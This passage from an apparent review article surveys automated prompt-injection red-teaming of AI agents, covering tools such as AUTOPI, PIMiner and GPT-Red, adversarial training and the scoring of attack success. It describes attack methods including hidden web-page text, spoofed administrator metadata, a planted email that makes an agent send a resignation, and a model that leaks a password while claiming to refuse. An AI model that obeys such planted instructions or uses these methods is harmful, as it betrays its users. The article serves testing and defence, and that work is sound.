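| T-MAP | Yes | Yes | 57.8% |

Reading the record of the run added less than six points when each cell learned only from its own attempts, but about 25 points when cells could learn from each other. This supports the complaint that PAIR wastes what it learns. However, 300 attempts over 64 cells is fewer than five per cell, which leaves little room for refinement. The gap might be smaller with hundreds of attempts per cell.

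The map of tool calls helped with attacks that need several steps. Without it, the share of attacks that ended in a tool error rose from 11% to 20%. When the agent could use several services, such as email and a file system, 46% of the distinct tool sequences that T-MAP found used more than one service, compared with 14% to 23% for the simpler methods.

*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks web agents by combining evolution with a growing library of strategies. It plants text in parts of a web page that human visitors can't see, and succeeds if the agent takes exactly the action the attacker wanted. A judge scores each attempt, giving credit for partial success. The attacker model alters strategies that scored badly, combines those that scored well, and saves what it learns. Within ten attempts, Genesis succeeded on 53.0% of 600 tasks against an agent based on GPT-4o and on 24.0%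 when the agent used GPT-5.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the tool's scores, which also stopped it from altering or combining strategies. Its success rate against the GPT-4o agent fell from 53.0% to 35.1%. When they stored the full record of the agent's responses in place of the scores, the rate recovered to 50.8%. A language model that can read the agent's responses seems to need little help from numerical scores or from altering and combining strategies.

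*NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) uses scores more directly. Its tool starts from a collection of over 128,000 hostile prompts. After each attempt, the score determines whether the tool moves to a different part of the collection, tries similar prompts or rewrites the current one. The tool also sends the target harmless requests and penalises unnecessary refusals, so an agent that refuses everything doesn't look secure.

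Over ten attempts, the full version of NAAMSE averaged a score of 79.8 out of 100, compared with 54.8 for rewriting alone and 42.9 for searching the collection alone. The highest score also matters, because a tester may need only one success. The full version first reached 100 on its second attempt and searching alone on its sixth, while rewriting alone never got above 80.4. All three runs began from the same prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, judge and rewriter. The comparison illustrates why a tool might need both rewriting and searching, but it is too small to establish how much each contributes.

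### Strategy libraries

A strategy library stores lessons from one set of attacks for use in the next. Genesis has one, and Wang and colleagues built PIMiner around one. The library is a set of readable files that change while the attacker's weights stay fixed. Each file describes a type of attack, the models and tasks it seems to suit, and the conditions under which it has failed.

PIMiner first chooses up to three relevant files from its library for a scenario. The attacker model then makes up to ten attempts, using those files, its history in the current scenario and a summary of what has worked on the same benchmark and target. When all the scenarios are finished, another model updates the library. If a file's strategy has failed repeatedly, this model narrows the range of cases the file lists as suitable for it.

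Wang and colleagues used four target models to build the library on 20 scenarios from AgentDojo and 20 from IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios drawn from a public competition. They then tested it on other scenarios. The figures are the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded within ten attempts.

| Target | Used to build the library | AgentDojo (30 scenarios) | IPI Arena (21 scenarios) |
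|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The library clearly transferred to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which PIMiner had never attacked. It succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in one scenario on each benchmark. All these models have since been superseded, and the test sets are small.

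PIMiner used a strong attacker model, Claude Opus 4.7, so comparing its results directly with PAIR's published scores would exaggerate the library's value. A fairer experiment removed the memory but kept the attacker model and number of attempts the same. Restoring the library and the summary raised the average success rate by 19.8 percentage points with one attacker model and by 17.8 with another. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to PAIR. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target, PAIR broke 11 of the 21 IPI Arena scenarios with the library and 3 without it.

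A library could also make a tool repetitive, because the tool makes more attempts with strategies that worked before. Developers who can read the files can check for this. Checking is much harder for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, because their knowledge is in the model's weights.

### Exploration and exploitation in AUTOPI

Every tool with a limited number of attempts must divide them between exploration, which tries something substantially different, and exploitation, which improves something already tried. The tool may keep refining an approach that will never work if it explores too little, or abandon a payload that needed one small change if it explores too much.

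AUTOPI, published in November 2026, makes this division explicit. Damianakis and Psounis gave it three phases, which a researcher can skip, repeat or reorder:

1. *Initialisation* tries a fixed payload, the seed.
2. *Exploration* has the attacker model write one payload for each of the 132 sub-techniques in PIATLAS.
3. *Exploitation* reworks payloads that failed. The attacker model sees the judge's diagnosis and the recent failed versions, and has to write a different version in the same style.

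The design assumes that successful payloads cluster by technique and that small edits rarely cross the gaps between clusters. If so, exploration finds the clusters and exploitation searches within them. Damianakis and Psounis treat this assumption as intuition and don't claim to have proved it.

The experiments covered three combinations of phases. The first, a sweep with a seed, takes up to 1 + 132 = 133 attempts. The second also reworks each failed payload three times, which raises the maximum to 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529. The third skips the sweep and reworks the seed up to 600 times, for a maximum of 601 attempts. The table shows the share of AgentDojo scenarios broken, out of about 949 for Qwen3.6-35B and 97 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

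| Strategy | Maximum attempts | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed only | 1 | 10.4% | 4.1% (4 scenarios) |
| Seed and sweep | 133 | 24.4% | 5.2% (5) |
| Seed, sweep and reworking | 529 | 42.9% | 6.2% (6) |
| Seed and reworking of the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 6.2% (6) |
| All runs combined | 1,130 | 70.6% | 7.2% (7) |

The figure of more than 70% against Qwen therefore comes from combining two runs, and no single strategy reached it. It is still much higher than the fixed seed's result.

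On AgentDojo, with 529 attempts each, exploitation (reworking the seed) broke 67.0% of the scenarios against Qwen, and the strategy with the sweep broke 42.9%. AgentDojo's seed is a strong starting point because the benchmark's designers wrote it for these scenarios. On IPI Arena, where the same seed broke nothing, the strategy with the sweep did better, breaking 14 of 41 scenarios while exploitation broke 12. A tester should probably improve a good payload if one is available, and otherwise has more reason to explore.

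Exploration also finds more kinds of successful attack, even when it breaks fewer scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result for ASPIRE. A search that only explored found 81 distinct vulnerabilities with a success rate of 40.0%, while one that only exploited found 24 with a success rate of 45.5%.

The results on Haiku 5.5 are much less impressive. Hundreds of revised attempts per scenario succeeded in only two more scenarios than the unrevised seed. The abstract accurately reports that AUTOPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than those of other adaptive tools, but this means it succeeded in six scenarios and the others in four or five. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for AUTOPI's 6.2% success rate is roughly 3% to 13%, so the ranking of the tools on this model could easily be due to chance.

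Haiku may resist this kind of attack, or a stronger attacker might have found more. Damianakis and Psounis used Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, as the attacker in every run, so their experiments can't separate these explanations.

### The price of an attempt

Attempts cost more with some tools than with others, mainly because the attacker model writes more. Damianakis and Psounis compared the tools on AgentDojo against Qwen. For AUTOPI, they used the strategy that reworks the seed. The success rates cover the three environments that all the tools support.

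| Tool | GPU-seconds per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI | 0.6 | 601 | 86.9% |
| AutoDojo | 2.9 | About 100 | 62.2% |
| PIMiner | 14.5 | 32 | 81.7% |

AUTOPI's and PIMiner's attempts fit within the same total computing budget, while AutoDojo used about three times its share. A fourth tool, which uses reinforcement learning, scored 96.9%, higher than the other three.

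Comparing tools on equal amounts of computing is reasonable for a developer paying for the test, but it favours tools whose attempts each use little computing. A real attacker may care more about the number of attempts, since any of them could be noticed. PIMiner looks better by that standard. It broke 31.9% of all AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for AUTOPI's seed, though its preparation used the same benchmark and target model. Other tools' own comparisons use other budgets, and each tool tends to look good under the budget its designers chose. *AutoDojo* gave every rival the number of agent runs that AutoDojo needs for six rounds, and Wang and colleagues allowed ten attempts.

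The figure of 0.6 GPU-seconds per agent run is also an estimate of useful work only. In the version with 529 attempts, AUTOPI made 305,400 agent runs, which comes to about 51 GPU-hours at that rate. The machines were occupied for about 96 GPU-hours because some sat idle towards the end. Against Haiku, the same version made 44,500 runs, and the published costs leave out the fees for using the model.

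### Known scenarios, free retries and text-only attacks

Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that AUTOPI benefits from knowing the user's request. Someone who plants text in a public web page rarely knows who will read it or why. *AutoDojo*'s attacker is closer to that situation because it needs one payload for many requests.

The test also doesn't penalize retries. The environment resets after each failure, and no one blocks the attacker or warns the user. Outside a test, several hundred suspicious emails to the same person would probably attract attention. The later attempts are still relevant, since an attacker might rehearse on a copy and send only the payload that worked. But the success rate after 601 attempts applies to an attacker who can rehearse without being caught.

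Retries also have diminishing returns. The 133 attempts broke 24.4% of the Qwen scenarios, but would have broken practically all of them if each attempt had independently had the seed's 10.4% chance of breaking any scenario. Some scenarios are much harder than others, and some may be impossible because the target can't complete the attacker's task even when a user asks for it directly.

On IPI Arena, AUTOPI's attacker model refused to pursue some of the goals, so 24% of the sweep's attempts produced no usable payload. The tool skips such cases without running the agent, so the scenarios it failed to break received an average of 378 runs instead of the full 529. A cautious attacker model can therefore make the target look safer than it is. By contrast, *T-MAP*'s success is partly due to an attacker model with relatively weak safety training.

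AUTOPI varies only the wording of a text payload, not its position, and doesn't use images or audio. Each payload in its sweep uses one sub-technique, although real attacks often combine several. It learns from failures but not from successes. Damianakis and Psounis ran the main tests without added defences. When they replayed successful payloads against agents protected by Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, three systems that restrict what an agent can do, between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. The attacker could not adapt to these defences, so the true rates could be higher.

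For multi-stage attacks, the fixed position and the single verdict at the end are probably the most serious restrictions. If a payload has to enter an agent's memory and change a tool call in a later session, a single failure at the end doesn't show the attacker model which step to fix. A record of tool calls helps only if it covers all the sessions. To deal with this, LAAF attacks one stage at a time and uses a payload that worked at one stage as the starting point for the next.

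## Training attacker models and hardening agents with their attacks

An attacker model that works from a prompt and a library of notes keeps the same weights however many agents it attacks. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the model itself gets better at attacking. The only tool in Damianakis and Psounis's comparison that used reinforcement learning succeeded in more scenarios than any other. Developers can also use a trained attacker's attacks to teach an agent to resist them, and OpenAI has done this on a growing scale since late 2025.

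### How reinforcement learning produces an attacker

The attacker model writes a payload x, the tool runs the target, and a reward function turns the outcome into a number r, for example 1 if the agent took the harmful action and 0 if it didn't. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to raise the average reward,

J(θ) = E[r(x)], with x written by the model with weights θ.

An attacker model can be trained without examples of good attacks. In one common method, the model writes several payloads for the same scenario, and training makes each one more or less likely according to A = r − (the group's average reward), where r is that payload's reward. Suppose a successful payload gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets 0. If two of eight payloads succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes get A = +0.75 and the failures get A = −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every A is zero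 and the model learns nothing from the scenario. An attacker therefore learns most from a target that it can beat only some of the time.

Rewarding success alone also tends to produce an attacker that repeats whatever worked first. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) noted that earlier methods usually achieved either variety or effectiveness but rarely both. They used automated methods to generate many different attack goals, then used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks for those goals, with a reward for differing from its own earlier attempts.

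Self-RedTeam trains one language model as both attacker and defender, a method known as self-play. Liu and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The model alternates between writing hostile prompts and answering them, and another model judges the results. As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. Liu and colleagues showed that if training reaches a point where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the defender will answer any attack safely. A real training run is not guaranteed to reach that point. Self-RedTeam also covered only chat, not agents that use tools.

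In December 2025, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a deployed agent, the one in its ChatGPT Atlas browser that clicks and types on web pages for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that it chose reinforcement learning partly because the method can cope with rare and late rewards. Getting an agent to make a bank transfer, for example, can take many steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it worked.

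The Atlas attacker tries each payload in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. The attacker uses this record to revise the payload, then runs it again. In one published case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

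According to OpenAI, the attacker could trigger harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. OpenAI published no success rates for the attacker. It trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released that version to all Atlas users.

### GPT-Red and the rules of its game

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, combines the Atlas attacker's practice attempts with self-play. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning of a production model. They call it the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. Each round goes as follows:

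1. The system picks a task, a defender model, a place for the attack (usually the result of a tool call) and a harmful goal, such as leaking a password.
2. GPT-Red drafts a payload and tries it on the defender. It sees the defender's response, often with the probabilities of the words in it, and revises the payload until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
3. Programs and language models check that the final payload obeys the rules. GPT-Red may change what a stranger could plausibly change, such as the body of an email, but not the user's own instruction files.
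4. The system inserts the payload, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. The system calculates a reward for each side, and training updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues describe this access as black-box, although Shi and colleagues would call it grey-box whenever GPT-Red sees the probabilities.

The practice attempts in the second step measurably help the attacker. In a separate experiment, an untrained attacker model broke more scenarios when it made its attempts in sequence, each informed by the last, than when it made the same number independently. The advantage grew with the number of attempts.

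The rewards for attacks on agents are not mirror images of each other. This table simplifies them.

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the harmful action | Yes, if the payload obeyed the rules | No |
| Ignores the payload and finishes the user's task | No | Yes |
| Ignores the payload but does not finish the task | No | No |

The last row keeps the defender from learning to do nothing. A reward for resistance alone would push it that way, because an assistant that never opens an email resists every attack sent by email. The row also keeps the attacker from earning a reward whenever the defender fails at the task. With such a reward, the attacker could learn to fill web pages with nonsense instead of writing prompt injections.

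An attacker can also exploit flaws in how reward is assigned. In one chat exercise, the defender was told not to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program recorded a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploit such ambiguities. These successes are evidence of a badly written rule or grader more than of a weak defender.

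In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker started with simple commands to ignore earlier instructions and later used more elaborate attacks. Its later versions were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, not just the latest one. Attackers trained against fixed models did well mainly against those models.

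Training against a single defender often led the attacker to settle on a narrow class of attack, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different strengths. When they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, the attacks it found for one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests it had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

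Self-play also produced the most resistant defenders. Defenders trained against a fixed attacker improved more slowly and ended up less resistant, even if that attacker could practise on them. These comparisons used chat tasks and a smaller model in the GPT-5 series, so they are more direct evidence for the method than for any claim about agents.

### Tests on a competition, a vending machine and a coding agent

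OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection, none of which it had trained on. OpenAI replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote to target GPT-5.1. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, reports success in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Part of that gap comes from practice rather than training. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better once it could try its attacks on the target. GPT-Red did better still. PIMiner, whose attacker model also had no special training, succeeded in more than half of its IPI Arena scenarios against GPT-5.1. That benchmark seems to come from the same competition, so an attacker can beat the human figure by a wide margin without reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues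 add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

The second test targeted Vendy, a live agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting Vendy to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The payload included invented metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator, a technique PIATLAS would class as structural spoofing.

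The vending-machine test shows that an attack developed on a copy can work on the original, which is the assumption behind letting a tester retry hundreds of times. But the test covered only one agent with three goals, and the simulation closely matched the real system. An outside attacker would usually have a less accurate copy.

The third test targeted Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red was given ten data-theft scenarios, none from its training. It could choose which to attack next and apply what it learned from one to another. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 three times each with the same setup. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones, using fewer tokens relative to what it achieved. With only ten scenarios, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but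 training seems to have helped most on the harder ones.

### Why 84% and 0.05% cannot be compared

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a process called adversarial training. OpenAI reports that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure and the 84% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the training nearly eliminated the problem.

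| | 84% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Scenarios | Attempts |
| Target | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Type of attack | Indirect, in content the agent reads | Direct, in a message to the model |
| Had the target trained on GPT-Red's attacks? | No | Yes |

Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 on the same competition scenarios, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This is a closer comparison because both figures concern indirect injection. The targets still differ, as they should in a before-and-after comparison.

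A success rate per attempt still can't be compared directly with the share of scenarios broken. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 100 scenarios and 4% of the 10,000 attempts succeed. All 400 successes could come from four scenarios, or every scenario could break four times, so the share of scenarios broken could be anything from 4% to 100%. The per-attempt rate for successive models is better evidence of progress. Wallace and colleagues measured it from GPT-5.3 onwards, and it fell with each release.

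A model's failure rate on direct prompt injections is also a poor guide to its rate on indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. According to the update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attempts, about 75 times the direct rate. Strangers reach an agent mainly through indirect injections, so the indirect rate is more relevant to most of the attacks in this field.

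### How far resistance carries over to new attacks

A model can learn to resist the attacks it is trained on without learning to resist others. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues withheld material from GPT-5.6's training. They sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding scenarios.

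GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It had clearly learned something general, since this part of its training didn't include coding scenarios of this kind. But it still failed at least 11% of the time on each of these tests, compared with 0.05% on another test. The comparison somewhat understates GPT-5.6's robustness, because the researchers chose attacks that had worked before, and grading errors can prevent any model from scoring 100%.

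Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition dataset provide a second check. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one recorded success was a grading mistake. However, people wrote these attacks for older models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on a newer set of attacks from the same series of competitions. The security company Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from early 2026 that covered coding, tool use and control of a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated ASR of 27.0% for the model on this set, where ASR is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds. The extra attempts and wider range of tasks account for some of the difference from its perfect score on the 2025 human attacks, but that score was still a poor guide to how well the model would resist the newer attacks.

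GPT-6 Astra, whose training extended the GPT-Red approach, makes it possible to compare progress on familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| The same, converted to 15 independent attempts | 44% | 3% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The middle row applies 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ to the row above it. Real attempts on one scenario are not independent, so the conversion is rough, but it makes the two tests more comparable. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 14 on OpenAI's own attacks and about 3 on Gray Swan's. Differences in difficulty between the two sets may explain some of this gap. A gap would also be expected if the model learned patterns specific to the attacker it trained with as well as a general resistance to injection.

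The low rates against GPT-Red also call for caution because OpenAI trained it only on defenders up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.6 during a test, but its weights had never adapted to that model. Attackers in the controlled runs improved by training against stronger defenders, so a successor trained against GPT-5.6 would probably break it more often. OpenAI expects this and describes a flywheel in which increasingly robust models and stronger attackers help train each other.

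The clearest success is against a single class of attack, in which planted text imitates a model's own reasoning and can lead the model to accept it as something it had already decided. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this weakness, and Ye and colleagues found it independently. On Wallace and colleagues' benchmark for such attacks, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The benchmark's attacks came from a trained attacker that specialised in them, so the figure measures how well OpenAI fixed a weakness it already knew about.

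### Whether hardened agents remain useful

In 2025, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an earlier use of adversarial training. They generated indirect injections with their automated attackers, then fine-tuned Gemini on examples in which the correct response ignored the injection and completed the user's original request. The attackers' success rates fell without a significant loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The model was still vulnerable, however, and Shi and colleagues recommended combining the training with other safeguards.

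OpenAI likewise tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and whether it refused legitimate requests more often, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. This check is essential because an agent can easily become harder to attack by becoming less useful, as the agent with the CaMeL defence did. Adversarial training seems to reduce usefulness much less, although neither company's check covers every legitimate task in which an agent has to follow instructions from a document.

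An agent that has learned to distrust text from its surroundings could dismiss a real warning. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍), a Chinese news report on the October 2026 release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, describes OpenAI's tests of whether these models respect warnings and access restrictions that they meet during a task. The models sometimes mistook a test's obstacles for prompt injections. OpenAI presents this as a problem for interpreting the test, but it might also matter in use.

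### What the recent system cards report

OpenAI uses the GPT-Red tests in its system cards, which makes several models comparable. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Direct injections | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

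The direct test, which OpenAI calls saturated, can no longer separate the best models, but the indirect test still can. On the indirect test, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-6 Sol, which improved only modestly on its predecessor. GPT-6 Luna, which free ChatGPT users get, appears to be slightly worse than the previous Luna, if OpenAI kept the test the same. Reports of GPT-6's resistance that quote only the best model's results, or only the direct test, would therefore mislead someone whose agent runs on Luna.

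OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks with attackers that had played no part in its training, including some that adapt over several turns of conversation. This makes the test more demanding than a replay of old attacks. Given n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models. However, the attackers are users asking for harmful help, so the test doesn't cover attacks in which a third party plants text for an agent to read.

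Resistance can also decline from one release to the next. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI observed that the new models had become easier to jailbreak and partly compensated by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes measurements of its behaviour, including its responses to attacks, less reliable.

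*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes results from an outside benchmark of 19 scenarios run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate stayed close to zero with 100 attempts. Anthropic has released newer models since the card appeared in spring 2026. The results don't show how Mythos Preview ranks against GPT-6 Astra, because Gray Swan tested the two on different attacks.

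### Attacks over several turns, and access to GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues state that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, image-based attacks, and jailbreaks. In some exercises it builds up a conversation with the defender turn by turn. But when it attacks agents, it controls one tool result or one set of ordinary files, usually at a position the system has chosen for it.

Such an attack can still set off dozens of actions, as the Atlas attacker's single planted email did. But GPT-Red usually cannot plant a second payload after seeing how the agent handled the first, or split an instruction between an email and a calendar entry. The published training also does not reward it for storing something in an agent's memory that takes effect in a later session. A low failure rate against GPT-Red's usual attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist the persistence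 and lateral movement stages of the promptware kill chain. OpenAI has, however, looked for at least one kind of attack that spreads, the self-replicating injection, by giving an attacker model that goal.

OpenAI also tested the model without the safeguards that surround it in a deployed product. Wallace and colleagues note that their exercise on the competition scenarios therefore overstates the success of real attackers. A deployed product should resist attacks like GPT-Red's better than the bare model does, but these results don't show whether its safeguards would also catch a slower attack over several sessions.

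OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it releases. It says this keeps the malicious skills it deliberately trained into GPT-Red away from attackers, while still letting it use GPT-Red to make its products more resistant. This precaution is sensible because GPT-Red broke nearly every target it faced, including a live agent. OpenAI's attacker models can also read reasoning that outsiders never see, an advantage OpenAI would lose if it shared the method's most sensitive inputs.

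Outsiders can't run GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 to confirm the 0.05% figure, or against a Claude or Gemini agent to see whether the comparison with human red-teamers holds there. They can train their own attackers, as academic groups have done, but with much less computing power. Tests by outside organisations such as Gray Swan partly make up for this. GPT-6 Astra did worse on Gray Swan's attacks than on GPT-Red's, even after a rough allowance for the number of attempts, so a developer choosing a model for an agent has good reason to look at outside results as well as OpenAI's own.

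## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and counting successes

Every success rate depends on a rule for scoring one run and a way of counting runs. Changing either can raise the rate without improving the attack.

Suppose a planted email tells an assistant to pay $500 into an attacker's account, and the assistant replies that it has made the payment. A tester could compare the account balances before and after (a state check), look for the right call to the payment tool (a tool-call check), ask a judge model to assess the run, or search the reply for a phrase such as "payment sent" (phrase matching). If the assistant never called the tool, the state and tool-call checks record a failure, but phrase matching records a success. The judge's verdict probably depends on whether it sees the tool calls or only the reply.

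### How each check goes wrong

| Method | False success | Missed success |
|---|---|---|
| State check | The user's own task caused the same change | The agent obeyed but got a detail wrong |
| Tool-call check | The call failed and nothing happened | The agent reached the same result with another tool |
| Judge model | The judge believed the agent's claim to have acted | A refusal in the reply misled the judge |
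| Phrase matching | The agent quoted the phrase in a warning | The agent acted without mentioning it |

State checks are the most objective of the four, but they can be too strict for some purposes. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the environment changes exactly as the attacker intended. *AgentArmor* (2025), which presents a defence for agents, objects that if an agent obeys the attacker but makes a typo in an email address, the attack is counted as a failure. The strict rule works for measuring whether, say, money reached the attacker, but it understates how often the model followed the planted instruction.

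*Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore adds a relaxed count, which includes tool calls with wrong or incomplete details. It also describes a misleading count of zero successful attacks against an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions. In the runs that the researchers inspected, the agent had often held back because a financial request was too vague. They then told the agent that it had enough information to act, so that the test would measure resistance to injection more than caution about missing details.

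Phrase matching produces both false positives and false negatives. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which no tools run and a program checks the model's written output. In a smart-home scenario, the attack succeeds if the model lists an unlocking action under "actions executed". There is no lock, so a success means only that the model claimed to have opened one. The claim is evidence that the model accepted the instruction, but an agent with working tools might have called the wrong tool or none at all.

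In another scenario, the model turns a meeting transcript into a list of tasks, and the attack succeeds if any task contains a particular account number. Even a task to investigate a suspicious transfer to that account would count as a success for the attacker. In a third scenario, a code reviewer fails if it approves a vulnerable program, but some attackers supplied a repaired version, which the reviewer could reasonably approve.

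The check can also miss leaks. To avoid counting refusals as leaks, the check in some scenarios ignores a protected value that appears near refusal wording. One of these filters reacted to a word in the protected email address, so it could hide a real leak. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole output for protected values, the number of successes rose from 108 to 152 out of 945. In some of the additional cases, the model repeated a value that the attacker had supplied. Excluding apparent approvals of repaired code reduced the total to 141.

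Software faults can count as successes too. In a competition on the same benchmark, the original records listed 4,277 wins for attackers, but in 838 of these the defending program had crashed, timed out or returned an error. LAAF, the stage-by-stage tool, also relies on matching phrases in replies, so its results need similar scrutiny.

An agent can also say it is refusing a request and still comply with it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 told the attacker that it could not share another user's credentials, then included the password in an explanation of how to format a database address. A program that checked only for refusals would have marked this response as safe.

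In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), reviewers read all 1,200 runs by hand and counted a success only if the agent completed the whole attack, for example by committing the altered code and pushing it to the company's repository. They separately recorded whether the final reply warned the user about the injection, which would be useful but wouldn't undo the change to the code.

### Errors by judge models

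Judge models can assess outcomes that a program can't easily check, such as whether an agent concealed a harmful action from its user. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 chatbot responses. One judge was a classifier trained for this purpose, and the others were small general-purpose models given short instructions. *Precision* is the share of a judge's reported successes that are real, and *recall* is the share of real successes that the judge finds. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes the judge reports for each real one.

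| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported successes per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 117 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 7 |

Success rates for the same responses could therefore differ by a factor of more than 15. Larger models with better instructions would probably do better than these three. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful response reversed between 39% and 88% of the general-purpose judges' correct verdicts. The classifier resisted this trick, but an attack that used its weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

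Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false successes, but it doesn't restore the ones the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common real successes are, so a tester can't safely carry it over from one dataset to another. The relationship is clearer in a formula from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*:

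expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the judge's recall, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly records as successes. Gao's figures imply an FPR of about 16% for the classifier. If the same error rates applied to an agent that attackers beat only 1% of the time, the expected ASR would be 0.974 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99, or about 17%, and almost all of the recorded successes would be false positives.

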